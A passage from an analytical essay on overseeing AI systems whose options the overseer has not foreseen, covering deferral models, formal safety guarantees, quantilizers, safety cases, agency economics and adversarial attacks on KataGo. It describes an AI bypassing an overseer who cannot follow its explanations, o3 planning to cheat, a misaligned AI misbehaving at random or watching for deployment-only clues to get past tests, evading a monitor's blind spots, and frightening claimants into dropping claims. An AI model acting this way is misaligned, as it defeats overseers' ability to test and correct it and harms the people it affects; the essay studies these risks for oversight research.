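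She would do better still if the AI could tell her which code it had. She would then approve the two combinations that work and refuse the other two, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, it can always wait for her decision without loss. Conversely, if she can tell the AI everything she has observed, it never needs to wait.

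Partial communication between the AI and its overseer never lowers the expected payoff, but it can make the AI wait less often. Suppose the AI may face three situations but can send only two different messages. With no messages, it may do best to wait in all three. With two, it may do best to use them for the two situations where the overseer's knowledge matters most, and to handle the third without asking. In the example that Garber and colleagues construct, always waiting is equally good, but a small increase in one of the payoffs makes waiting less the better choice.

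Giving the human more information can have the same effect. In a variant of the file example, her computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If she sees only the first digit, the AI does best to wait every time, and the expected payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the expected payoff rises to 4/3, but the AI waits for only one of the two types of code.

The human gains in all of these cases, since she and the AI receive the same payoff. Garber and colleagues still see reason for concern, because the payoff in a model may leave out some of what she cares about. She also has to know that the AI shares her goals. She may not be able to tell whether an AI skipped a question because the answer was obvious or because it wanted to avoid a refusal, so the number of questions an AI asks is a poor measure of its safety.

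The model also assumes that asking takes none of her time or attention. If each question took time and attention worth 0.5 to her, asking about all code and explaining it would be worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Running legacy code without asking would also be worth 1.75 − 0.25 = 1.5, since the AI would ask only half the time. If each question took any more time and attention than that, the AI should run legacy code without asking, even though she would make the right decision if asked.

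### Missing facts and missing concepts

The human in these games knows that the code may be legacy or modern and what would happen in each case. She is uncertain only about which kind she has. An overseer who is unaware of an option is in a worse position, because she lacks the concept of that option.

Suppose she has never heard of legacy code and assumes all code is modern. The AI waits every time and truthfully labels the code, but she does not know what "legacy" means. She refuses all code on version 1.0 and approves all code on version 2.0, and the expected payoff falls from 2 to 1, the same as if the AI had told her nothing. The AI would again do better to run legacy code without asking. In this example, an AI that shares her goals has a reason to bypass her whenever she cannot understand its explanations. Teaching her what the word means removes that reason.

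### Asking an AI to explain itself

An overseer can ask an AI whether it plans to do anything she would object to, even if she has never thought of the option and so can't ask about it directly. There is some evidence that this can work, since o3 told METR that its plan to cheat went against the user's intentions. But METR did not punish o3 for that answer, and a system trained with rewards for winning approval would have a reason to answer differently.

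A truthful explanation can also leave an overseer with the wrong idea. Schut and colleagues observe that any description of a new concept in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, because the words come from those concepts. An overseer who reads that a system will "adjust its tone" may feel that she understands because she knows what tone is. Schut and colleagues wrote descriptions of AlphaZero's ideas themselves and admit that these may not capture the ideas fully, which is partly why they taught the grandmasters with examples.

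Their experiment suggests that having her predict what the system would do in cases she had not seen, such as which message it would send to each of a dozen claimants, would test an explanation better than asking her whether it was clear. If she predicts no better after reading the explanation than she did before, it has not helped her understand. The test is slow. Each grandmaster saw 12 puzzles per concept, counting repeats, so an overseer learning 100 new options at that rate would need 1,200 cases. She would have to choose which options were worth the effort before she understood them.

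Accurate predictions alone would not be enough for her to judge whether the messages were acceptable. For that, she could ask the AI to forecast results she already knows how to interpret, such as how many claimants will withdraw and how many of those had valid claims, and then check the forecasts in a small trial. She would not need to understand how the AI achieves these results. But she would have to decide what to count, so both the forecast and the trial would miss any harm she had not thought of.

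## What can a safety guarantee promise when some options are unknown?

An overseer who cannot study an AI system's options one by one might ask for a proof that none of them does harm. Such a proof needs a set A of actions, a set W of ways the world might be, and a set H of harmful outcomes. It shows that:

for every action a in A and every world w in W, the result of a in w is not in H.

A proof can fail to cover an unforeseen option because of a gap in any of the three sets. In the claims example, A might not include messages to claimants. Or A might include them, but W might contain no claimant who gives up when frightened. Or A and W might include both the messages and such claimants, but H might contain only wrong payments, so that a claimant who drops a valid claim does not count as harmed. In each case the proof remains valid after somebody discovers the frightening messages, but it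 never applied to them. Carroll's guarantee for contracts avoids the first gap because it covers every possible action, but it has the third because it counts only output.

### What "cannot" leaves open

Developers may describe a safe system as one that cannot do harm. In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang (2026) uses Coalition Logic, a logic of what groups of players can bring about, to study what such a claim means. A group C can ensure an outcome φ, written ⟨C⟩φ, if its members have a combination of actions that leads to φ whatever everyone else does. Wang introduces an operator for inability, defined as ¬⟨C⟩φ. This formula is true when, for every combination of actions open to C, the other players have some combination that avoids φ.

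An AI that cannot force a harmful outcome may still be able to make it likely. Suppose the AI can send the claimant a frightening message, after which she can withdraw her claim or persist with it. Because she can persist, the AI cannot ensure that she withdraws, even if nine in ten claimants would. Wang therefore warns that a system's inability to force a harmful outcome is not a complete safety guarantee.

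An overseer is not necessarily in control just because the AI cannot guarantee that it will escape detection. Suppose the AI picks one of two accounts to misuse while the overseer picks one to audit, and neither sees the other's choice. The overseer cannot be sure of catching the misuse, even though the AI cannot be sure of escaping the audit.

The overseer needs a stronger statement, that all the players together, including the claimants, cannot bring about the harm. Wang shows that this is true exactly when no combination of their actions leads to the harm. Proving the weaker statement for each AI system separately is not enough. For example, if a large payment needs approval from two systems, they can ensure a fraudulent payment together even though neither can alone.

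Both statements depend on which actions the model lists. The stronger one can become false if anybody, including a claimant, turns out to have an unlisted action, and the weaker one can become false if the AI does. Wang's logic takes the lists as given, and he notes that it does not distinguish real inability from unawareness of available actions. If an overseer writes the lists herself, "the AI cannot do this" may only mean that she has not thought of a way for it to do so.

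### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for producing such guarantees comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Joseph Halpern, who developed much of the logic of unawareness, is one of the 17 authors. They propose to equip an AI system with three components:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
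- A safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The definition also says that the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Where it cannot be exact, it should preferably err by including too much. Engineers already build such models by hand for some aircraft controllers. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could write the models and human experts could audit them. They also suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check the specification against every one.

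Critics doubt that anyone can build a model that is both complete and useful. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, asks how to build such a model of human psychology, or how to write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting that psychology. Another calls it "risible" to claim that non-trivial versions of the proposal are feasible.

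If the insurance company's model allows any claimant to react to any message in any way, it leaves out no reaction, but then no message is provably safe and the AI cannot write to anyone. Before the AI can send even a reminder, somebody has to assume that reminders do not frighten people. Each such assumption makes the guarantee more useful but adds another way the model could be wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each of n steps, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. The formula works for errors whose frequency people can estimate. For effects that nobody has conceived of, ε is a guess,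 like the probability that the claims overseer assigned to her virtual move.

Their second reply is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This seems right, but the overseer may not have that model. If she asks the AI to write it down, she has to check that nothing is missing, which is harder than checking that what it contains is correct.

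They also argue that the objection would apply to every safety strategy, because all of them rely on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes its assumptions explicit. This is an advantage for assumptions people know they are making. An expert can dispute "reminders do not frighten people" if the model states it, but if nobody has thought about fright, the model may not include that assumption.

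Agustín Martinez Suñe points out in an online exchange with another critic that the proposal does not guarantee a zero failure rate, because the specification may allow some probability of harm. This makes the aim more realistic, but allowing for a known kind of harm does not cover unknown kinds.

### Proofs about the software around the AI

A narrower guarantee is possible without a model of people. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes to verify the software between an AI agent and the outside world, without proving anything about the AI itself. The proof treats the AI as a procedure that could return any value of the type the software accepts as an action, so it covers every value the AI could choose, including ones nobody has imagined. The method's first application is to PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework for building agents.

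A proof like this could show that no message leaves the company except to the claimant whose file is open, and it would hold for every possible message. But it could not show that the messages frighten no one, because that depends on what happens after they leave. The proof would solve the missing-action problem, at least for actions that pass through the software, but not the missing-effect and missing-harm problems.

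The main public programme in the field, Safeguarded AI, has also narrowed its focus. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, launched it under Dalrymple's leadership. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical industries. The programme was also to pay a dedicated team to develop the AI capabilities that the method needed.

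ARIA (2025) says it abandoned the search for that team in November 2025, shortly before applications closed, because AI was improving so fast that the programme's leaders expected many of those capabilities to arrive anyway. It has since cancelled that part of the programme and expanded its work on mathematical tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the updated programme applies the tools to cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

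ARIA made this change for reasons other than unforeseen options, but cybersecurity is a better setting for a proof than an insurance office, because a program's behavior follows largely from its code. Even in cybersecurity, a model of the code can leave out the hardware, as Thompson's evolved circuit illustrates, or the employee who gives away a password.

### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Some bounds on harm can be set without listing the dangerous options. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one for a system whose objective leaves out something important. In an example from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a system tries to win as much money as possible on the stock market, and its objective does not account for whether it crashes the market. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts with a trusted distribution of plans, such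 as the plans experienced people would choose. It ranks these by its objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

Suppose that trusted people choose plan a with probability p(a), and that it does harm h(a), which is never negative. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer multiplies each by 1/q, and it gives every other plan a probability of zero. So it chooses any plan a with probability at most p(a)/q, and its expected harm is at most

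Σ (p(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a) × h(a),

which is 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted people. If they cause a disaster once in a million times and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 times. It reaches this limit only if every disastrous plan is in the top 1%.

The overseer only needs to know how often trusted people cause disasters, not which plans are disastrous. A simple version of the method is to draw 100 plans from the trusted distribution and carry out the best one. The chance of choosing a particular plan a is no higher than the chance of drawing it at least once, which is at most 100 × p(a), so the same bound holds.

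She gives up the AI's ability to find plans that people would hardly ever choose. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play move 37 once in 10,000 times. The table shows the highest probability that a quantilizer could give to a plan that rare, and the upper bound on its probability of causing a disaster if that probability is one in a million for trusted people.

| q | Highest probability of a one-in-10,000 plan | Bound on the probability of a disaster |
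|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 1 (no guarantee) |

A quantilizer chooses only plans that trusted people might choose. Like a permitted list, it therefore excludes wholly new plans, whether harmful or welcome.

The bound also requires her to count harm without subtracting benefits and to apply the method to whole plans. If she subtracted benefits, large benefits from some plans could offset large harms from others in the average, and the quantilizer might select only the harmful ones. If a system takes the top 1% at each of three steps instead of applying the method to the whole plan, the three factors of 100 multiply to a million, and the guarantee disappears. Steps that are each fairly ordinary can add up to a very unusual plan, just as permitted actions can combine into unlisted plans.

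The quantilizer must also sample from the distribution she trusts. Developers would probably use a model that imitates people, perhaps poorly. If people would never take some disastrous action but the model gives it a probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take it 1% of the time.

Finally, she has to know that the rate is no higher than one in a million. About three million independent cases without a disaster would make her 95% confident of that. But whoever recorded those cases may not have recognised every harm. Harm can also depend on how many people or AIs do the same thing. A trading strategy that is safe for one person could crash the market if a million copies of an AI used it on the same day.

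### Asking before doing something new

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that avoids causing events that have never happened before. The agent has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action on its behalf. It also has a large collection of world models, each with a probability that it updates as it learns. At each step it does the following:

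1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction β of its beliefs, such as 95%.
2. It finds the plan with the best worst-case reward across the models it has kept.
3. It picks a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and estimates the reward from acting as the mentor would.
4. It hands the decision to the mentor if that estimate beats its own worst case by more than a randomly drawn margin, or if the worst-case reward of every plan is zero. Otherwise it acts on its own plan.

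Suppose that no claimant has ever withdrawn a claim after a threat. The collection includes the true model and a twin that makes the same predictions until the first such withdrawal, after which it predicts zero reward forever. Until then, no observation can distinguish the two models, so the twin never becomes less probable relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the twin in its calculations, and any plan that immediately causes such a withdrawal has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

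The collection contains such a twin for every event that a program can detect within certain limits on time and memory. The agent therefore considers possibilities that the overseer has never conceived of, without her having to describe them. She also does not have to recognise a dangerous plan when the agent proposes it, because the mentor chooses an action without reviewing the agent's. She only has to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster by accident.

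Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent avoids being the first to cause a given event, for its whole lifetime, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model, and c is the twin's initial probability divided by w. Suppose w is 0.01 and c is 0.001. For 99% confidence, 1 − β must be 0.0000001, so the agent must be 99.99999% pessimistic. At 95%, the formula guarantees nothing. Letting the mentor act alone at first can help, because the agent may then become much more confident in the true model.

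Under the theorem, the overseer can choose a β for any event she has in mind, but no single β below 100% works for all events. She cannot calculate c for an event she has never thought of, so she does not know whether her β is high enough. Demanding ever more pessimism would not solve this, because almost everything is unprecedented in some respect. For example, every letter to a new claimant is the first to that person. An agent that took all such novelties seriously would keep deferring to the mentor and be of little use.

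In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor and hardly ever asks for help. It can even earn more. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, but the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. However, Cohen and Hutter prove this only in the limit, and they know of no finite bound on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level in such general environments. Their proofs also assume that the true model is in the collection. A collection large enough to make that plausible is far too large to compute with, and they offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent.

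The protection also ends once the event has happened. If the mentor sends a threatening letter by mistake and a claimant withdraws, the agent has a precedent. It may still avoid threats if they earn low rewards, but the theorem no longer applies.

### Who decides what is unsafe?

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes an AI system that learns when to ask a human. At each step, the AI chooses to act or ask while the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. If the AI asks and the human oversees, she can replace the AI's proposed action or shut the system down. Otherwise the action goes ahead, so choosing to oversee has no effect when the AI acts without asking.

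Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, the human does not lose when the AI gains by acting rather than asking. First, both parties' payoffs must respond in the same way to a shared quantity, apart from a part of each payoff that the party's own choices cannot affect. Second, that part of the human's payoff must not fall when the AI stops asking. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward, and the result is then obvious because whatever raises one reward raises the other.

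They also prove a weaker version for cases where the human's and the AI's payoffs differ by at most δ. In this version, the human gains whenever the AI gains more than 2δ. In the claims example, the frightening messages are worth 5 to the AI and −10 to the overseer, so δ is at least 15. The result would apply only if the AI gained more than 30, but it gains 2.

To build the shared reward, Overman and Bayati subtract a large penalty for each unsafe action, a small penalty when the AI asks, and another small one when the human oversees. They prove that the best joint strategy is always safe and uses as little oversight as possible. The human does not need to understand the task or know which safe actions are useful. For example, an amateur programmer could rely on a far more capable assistant by using a rule such as "do not delete important files".

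But "safe" here means not on a list of unsafe actions that somebody has specified for each situation. In the paper's simulation, the penalty is 50 for a violation, 0.1 for asking and 0.05 for overseeing. Asking is better than committing a listed violation, because the combined penalty of 0.15 is much less than 50. But a harmful action that is not on the list carries no penalty, so the AI's best strategy is to take it without asking. The method enforces a list of forbidden actions efficiently, but its guarantee requires the human to be able to identify those actions in advance.

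The simulation shows that this can work well when the list is complete. A program had learned to cross a 15-by-15 grid, and the researchers then declared a random quarter of the open squares off limits. If the program asked while the human was overseeing, she made a random safe move. After training, the pair no longer entered the forbidden squares and still reached the goal, though by a longer route. Every square was visible and correctly labeled, so the experiment did not test what happens when a dangerous square has no label.

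### Is containment uncomputable?

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that containing a superintelligence is impossible because nobody can compute whether an arbitrary program will do harm. Their argument relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program.

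Suppose a procedure could always determine whether a program would do harm. For any harmless program T, we can write a second program that runs T and then does something harmful if T stops. The second program does harm exactly when T stops, so the procedure could decide whether any harmless program stops. Turing's result rules this out, so no such procedure can exist.

The argument is sound, but it only rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. It may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. For example, it is easy to show that a program that prints one word and stops will never send an email. A checker can also approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest. It will reject some harmless programs, but developers can rewrite those or do without them. Engineers use formal verification this way, and they can design a system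 from the start so that a proof is possible.

The result also concerns calculation rather than awareness, since it would hold even if people had a complete and exact list of everything harmful.

### Safety cases and unknown objections

Most evidence about AI safety falls short of mathematical proof. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers of dangerous systems should have to present a safety case with quantified guarantees, because failing to find problems shows little by itself. They point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of release.

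The numbers in a safety case also depend on unstated conditions. In one example, a self-driving car completes a million miles without a failure, which suggests a failure rate of less than one per million miles (the upper limit at 95% confidence is about three per million). But other drivers may behave more aggressively once they get used to such cars, and the estimate may then no longer hold.

Combining safeguards raises a similar problem. If two monitors each miss 1% of harmful plans and their failures are independent, together they miss one in 10,000. But suppose one harmful plan in 1,000 is of a kind that the designers of both monitors never thought of. Both monitors may miss all such plans, and if they do, together they miss at least one harmful plan in 1,000, however well they catch the rest.

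Safety engineers call an objection that would undermine part of the argument a defeater. They can record each defeater and explain why it does not apply, or change the system so that it no longer does. Like a forbidden list, this record covers only what somebody has already raised. Reviewers who did not build the system may raise other objections, and a developer can pay them for each one they find. The safety case can also list conditions under which it lapses, such as a new tool, a change in how people use the system, or any incident that the argument did not predict. The last condition works even if nobody has described the missing objection beforehand, but somebody has to notice the incident.

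An overseer can also make an allowance for objections that nobody has found. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has an undiscovered flaw, and that the risk would then be 10%. The overall risk is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001,

or one in 1,000. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Improving the proof until it promises one in ten million would make almost no difference, whereas cutting the system's access so that a flaw would be half as likely to lead to disaster would halve the risk.

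The 1% is a guess, and a record of how earlier approved safety cases turned out would be the best way to improve it. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before better theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. An engineer in 1880 could have used those collapses to judge how far to trust a new design. Developers of highly capable AI systems do not yet have a comparable record.

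## Where does the comparison with economic models of unawareness break down?

Developers who lack a record of their own might look to the one in economics. People have long hired others who know more than they do, and economists have studied for decades how this goes wrong. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson explained why he finds their results reassuring. He was replying to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that AI systems pursuing easily measured goals, or seeking influence, would gradually take control away from people.

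### The dispute over agency economics

In economics, an agency failure occurs when a principal gets less from an agent than she would if she could see everything he knew and did. An agency rent is what the agent earns beyond the minimum needed to hire him. Hanson expects both to grow roughly in proportion to the work. A firm that did twice as much through its agents would then get about twice the value and lose about twice as much to them, so it would still be better off. People would end up worse off only if the losses grew faster than the gains, and Hanson knows of no result in the literature suggesting that they would.

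Hanson adds that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet still find only modest losses. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom would do worse on average by choosing abler ones. He puts the burden of argument on anyone who claims that AI is different.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019) with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III, the protector of his nephew Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, at about ten, and his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong concludes that economists find modest losses because they study settings where strong institutions punish betrayal. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions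 or rivals being able to restrain AI systems too.

A list of deposed children is weak evidence that a gap in ability is dangerous because, as one commenter on Armstrong's reply points out, it should be compared with how often adult rulers were deposed. If advisers depose child and adult rulers equally often, the gap makes no difference. These coups were also not cases of unawareness, since everyone at court knew that a regent might seize the throne. Armstrong's examples are about enforcement, and he seems right about that.

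Another comment on Armstrong's reply points out a deeper problem with Hanson's argument, which is that a model in which every agent is perfectly rational cannot show what happens as agents become smarter. "Perfectly rational" means that the agent picks the best action from a list the economist has written down. In the claims example, an AI that chooses perfectly between honest work and the known shortcut does no harm. The harm comes when X is added to the list. Hanson says that agency problems get harder when more of what agents know and do is hidden. A more capable agent could therefore cause larger losses because it has more to hide, even if capability does no harm when everything else stays equal.

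In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the agency literature and consulted several economists. They found that nearly all the models give the principal a complete list of the agent's actions. Such models cannot be evidence against harm from unforeseen actions, because they assume there are none. Carlier and Davidson did not expect models of unawareness to help much either, because their conclusions follow too directly from their assumptions. In one such model, an employer is unaware that her worker can improve his short-term results at her expense, and she loses when he does. The model assumes that she overlooks this option, whereas it is an open question whether people will overlook a catastrophic option available to an AI.

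Hanson answered that ordinary agency relations are full of unawareness. If it caused a large share of real agency problems, he argued, economists would have had good reason to put it in their models. So either unawareness of an AI's options is very different in kind or scale from the everyday sort, or models of it would be a real contribution. He did not object to simple models, since supply and demand is one too. Carlier and Davidson accepted that their scenarios involve unawareness on a different scale, and that this counts against those scenarios. But they thought this difference would follow fairly naturally if AI systems suddenly became far more intelligent than people.

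Hanson is right about everyday life. Homeowners hire surveyors and patients trust doctors, and most of them do well despite having little idea of what these experts could do to them. Carlier and Davidson are right about the simplest models. Nobody can learn from the payoff table in the claims example that X is harmful, because whoever wrote the table assumed it by entering −10. But their criticism does not fit Carroll's theorem on sharing output or Auster and Pavoni's finding that agents hide moderate options, neither of which is obvious from its assumptions. Such results can help an overseer decide what to do in case she has missed something, but whether they apply to her depends on how well their assumptions fit an AI system.

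### What the AI has overlooked

Economists who study delegation usually assume that only the principal overlooks something, although Heifetz and colleagues allow each party to be aware of things the other overlooks. The game of Go provides good evidence that a highly capable AI can also overlook things that people easily grasp.

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's neural network about any position. It learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then to surround the ring and capture it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't show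 that it is losing until one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

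People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

In this respect, an overseer is better off than the models suggest. She may know of a check that a more capable AI has not anticipated, or be able to find one, though finding one may take a lot of work. Players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before they did. They found it by training a program against a copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training.

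An AI's blind spots can also hurt the overseer who relies on it. A fraudster might discover that the AI reviewing claims approves any claim written in a certain way. If the overseer uses a second AI to monitor the first, a blind spot in the monitor could let a much weaker system evade it.

### Unawareness or miscalculation?

KataGo knew the rules and could consider every legal move, so its failure was like the chess player's, not the homeowner's. Players in economic models never fail this way, because economists assume that players work out all the consequences of whatever they can conceive of.

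Real overseers do fail to put together facts they already know. The claims overseer knows that the AI can send messages, that messages can frighten people, and that frightened people sometimes give up. If she reasoned as well as a player in an economic model, she would have combined these facts and thought of X. Only three of the eleven recorded surprises discussed earlier clearly involved an option that nobody had imagined. A good deal of what people call unawareness of an AI's options is probably miscalculation or inattention, though nobody has measured how much.

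This is mostly good news for overseers, because more thought can correct a miscalculation. In the Go experiments, the team's expert picked ten positions in which KataGo still had a winning move but missed it after examining about 1,600 positions. When KataGo examined 500,000, it found a winning move in eight of the ten.

Those ten positions came from games against an early version of the attacker. A later version, trained against opponents that looked further ahead, set longer traps: KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 against the early version. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while examining a million positions per move. When they let it examine a billion, it still chose a losing move in all five. Extra thought therefore helps less when an opponent keeps making the problem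 harder. An overseer can expect it to work better on an AI that has no reason to hide its plans than on one that has learned to hide them from her.

Imperfect reasoning also makes the overseer's position worse in a way the models leave out. In the models, a principal can work out exactly what will happen if she permits the options she knows. A real overseer may misunderstand what those options do, especially in combination, and a list of permitted actions then protects her less than the theory implies.

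In the models, a principal also understands any option as soon as somebody mentions it. This assumption is reasonable for an option like the photo check, but it makes her position look better than it is when the option depends on unfamiliar concepts, as AlphaZero's ideas did for the grandmasters.

But how hard an option is to understand depends on more than who discovered it. A program found the ring trick, but people can easily teach a novice to defend against it. KataGo's developer has had much more trouble teaching KataGo to do so.

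### Tests that the AI cannot recognise

An overseer can make many copies of an AI system, put each in a different situation and compare what they do, which a homeowner cannot do with her surveyor. She can also examine the system's internal workings, as researchers did with AlphaZero, and retrain it if she dislikes what she finds. The principals in most economic models can do none of these things, so the models make the overseer's position look worse than it is.

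*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies an overseer who can keep an AI from knowing whether a task is a test. The AI may share her aims or have conflicting ones. If it has conflicting aims and can recognise tests, it behaves well until she deploys it, so she learns nothing from the tests. Suppose instead that every test looks like the real task and that the AI remembers nothing between runs. An AI with conflicting aims would then fail the first test if it always misbehaved, but if it always behaved well, it would pass and never get what it wants, even after deployment. Its best strategy is to misbehave at random some of the time, hoping that this happens only after deployment.

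To see how well this works, suppose that misbehaving in deployment is worth 9 to the AI, behaving well in deployment is worth −1, and not being deployed is worth 0. The overseer deploys it only if it behaves well in all n tests. If it behaves well with probability p each time, its expected payoff is

pⁿ × [9(1 − p) − p] = pⁿ(9 − 10p),

which is highest when p = 0.9 × n/(n + 1). With 10 tests, p is about 0.82, and the AI passes them all about 13% of the time. With 100 tests, it behaves well slightly more often, but its chance of passing them all falls to about one in 100,000.

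The AI in this example would rather not be deployed than behave well. Chen and colleagues show that if the AI had the opposite preference, the overseer could get it to behave well every time.

The tests do not have to be perfect imitations. Even if the AI notices clues about whether a run is real, the overseer can still catch it if she runs enough tests and sticks to her rule for deploying it. But every clue must appear in the tests often enough. If the AI can find a clue that appears only in real runs, it can behave well until it sees that clue. Making every clue appear often enough may be hard, since language models already try to work out whether they are being tested and sometimes succeed.

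This approach helps an overseer who is unaware of some options mainly because she does not need to know in advance which actions are harmful. Chen and colleagues assume only that she can observe and understand the results after the AI acts. She might therefore discover the frightening messages by watching the AI send them to simulated claimants.

But the simulation has to be able to produce the harm. If the simulated claimants cannot be frightened, the overseer will see only some oddly worded letters. The AI might also notice that nobody reacts to threats and conclude that it is being tested.

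### What retraining repairs

If a test reveals a harmful option, the overseer can train the AI not to use it. A principal who employs people has no equivalent except replacing them. The history of KataGo shows how much protection such training can give.

Wang and colleagues first found an attacker that tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon, though this worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. They added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. When they repeated their search against the repaired program, they found the ring trick.

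In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training the program on positions from the ring attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against KataGo's May 2023 version, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. In one, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat KataGo, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program from scratch using a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defending program. The table shows the attackers' win rates by the number of positions the defending program examined per move.

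| Defending program | 4,096 positions | 65,536 positions |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo after a year of training on ring positions | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo after 1.4 years of such training | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | 59% | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | – | 78% |

All the attackers in the table captured rings of some kind. The rings differed in size and in what was inside them, but these differences hardly matter to human players, and amateurs can defend against every version. KataGo seems to have learned to avoid particular rings without learning what they have in common. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that did not involve rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. This attack beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but it worked less well when KataGo examined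 more.

The repairs still helped. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power compared with finding it. A new attacker that used less than 5% as much computing power as the nine-round version of KataGo beat that version 81% of the time when KataGo examined 512 positions, but only 4% of the time when KataGo examined 4,096.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network and cut the ring attack's estimated chance of success from about 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 existing games, so the result does not show how the combined network would do against an attacker trained to beat it. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training language models against attackers that kept learning also made the models steadily better at resisting attacks in separate tests.

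An overseer who can retrain her agent is better off than the models suggest, but training against one harmful option may not remove similar ones. If she trains the claims AI not to threaten people, it may learn to request documents repeatedly until they give up, and she then has to find that option too.

### Options that grow

Most of the models fix the agent's options before the principal makes her choice. An AI system gains options as it learns and whenever someone gives it a new tool, so even a complete list of its options today could be incomplete next month. In this respect, the overseer is worse off than the principal in those models.

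New options can also appear suddenly. According to Tseng and colleagues, the attacker that discovered the ring trick made little progress for the equivalent of a few hundred days on one graphics processor, then abruptly found a strategy that worked even when KataGo looked far ahead. Someone testing the attacker shortly before then would have had no reason to expect that strategy.

The overseer has some control over this growth. She can freeze the system's network after testing it, and test each new version before she uses it. A frozen system can still find new options if its surroundings change, for instance when the insurance company connects it to the payments database.

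Overseers learn too, because they can see from each reported incident what to look for. Whether they can keep up depends on how fast the systems change. A comment on Armstrong's reply points out that the institutions that restrain human agents developed over a long time, as people discovered what could go wrong. People may have less time to develop institutions that can restrain AI systems.

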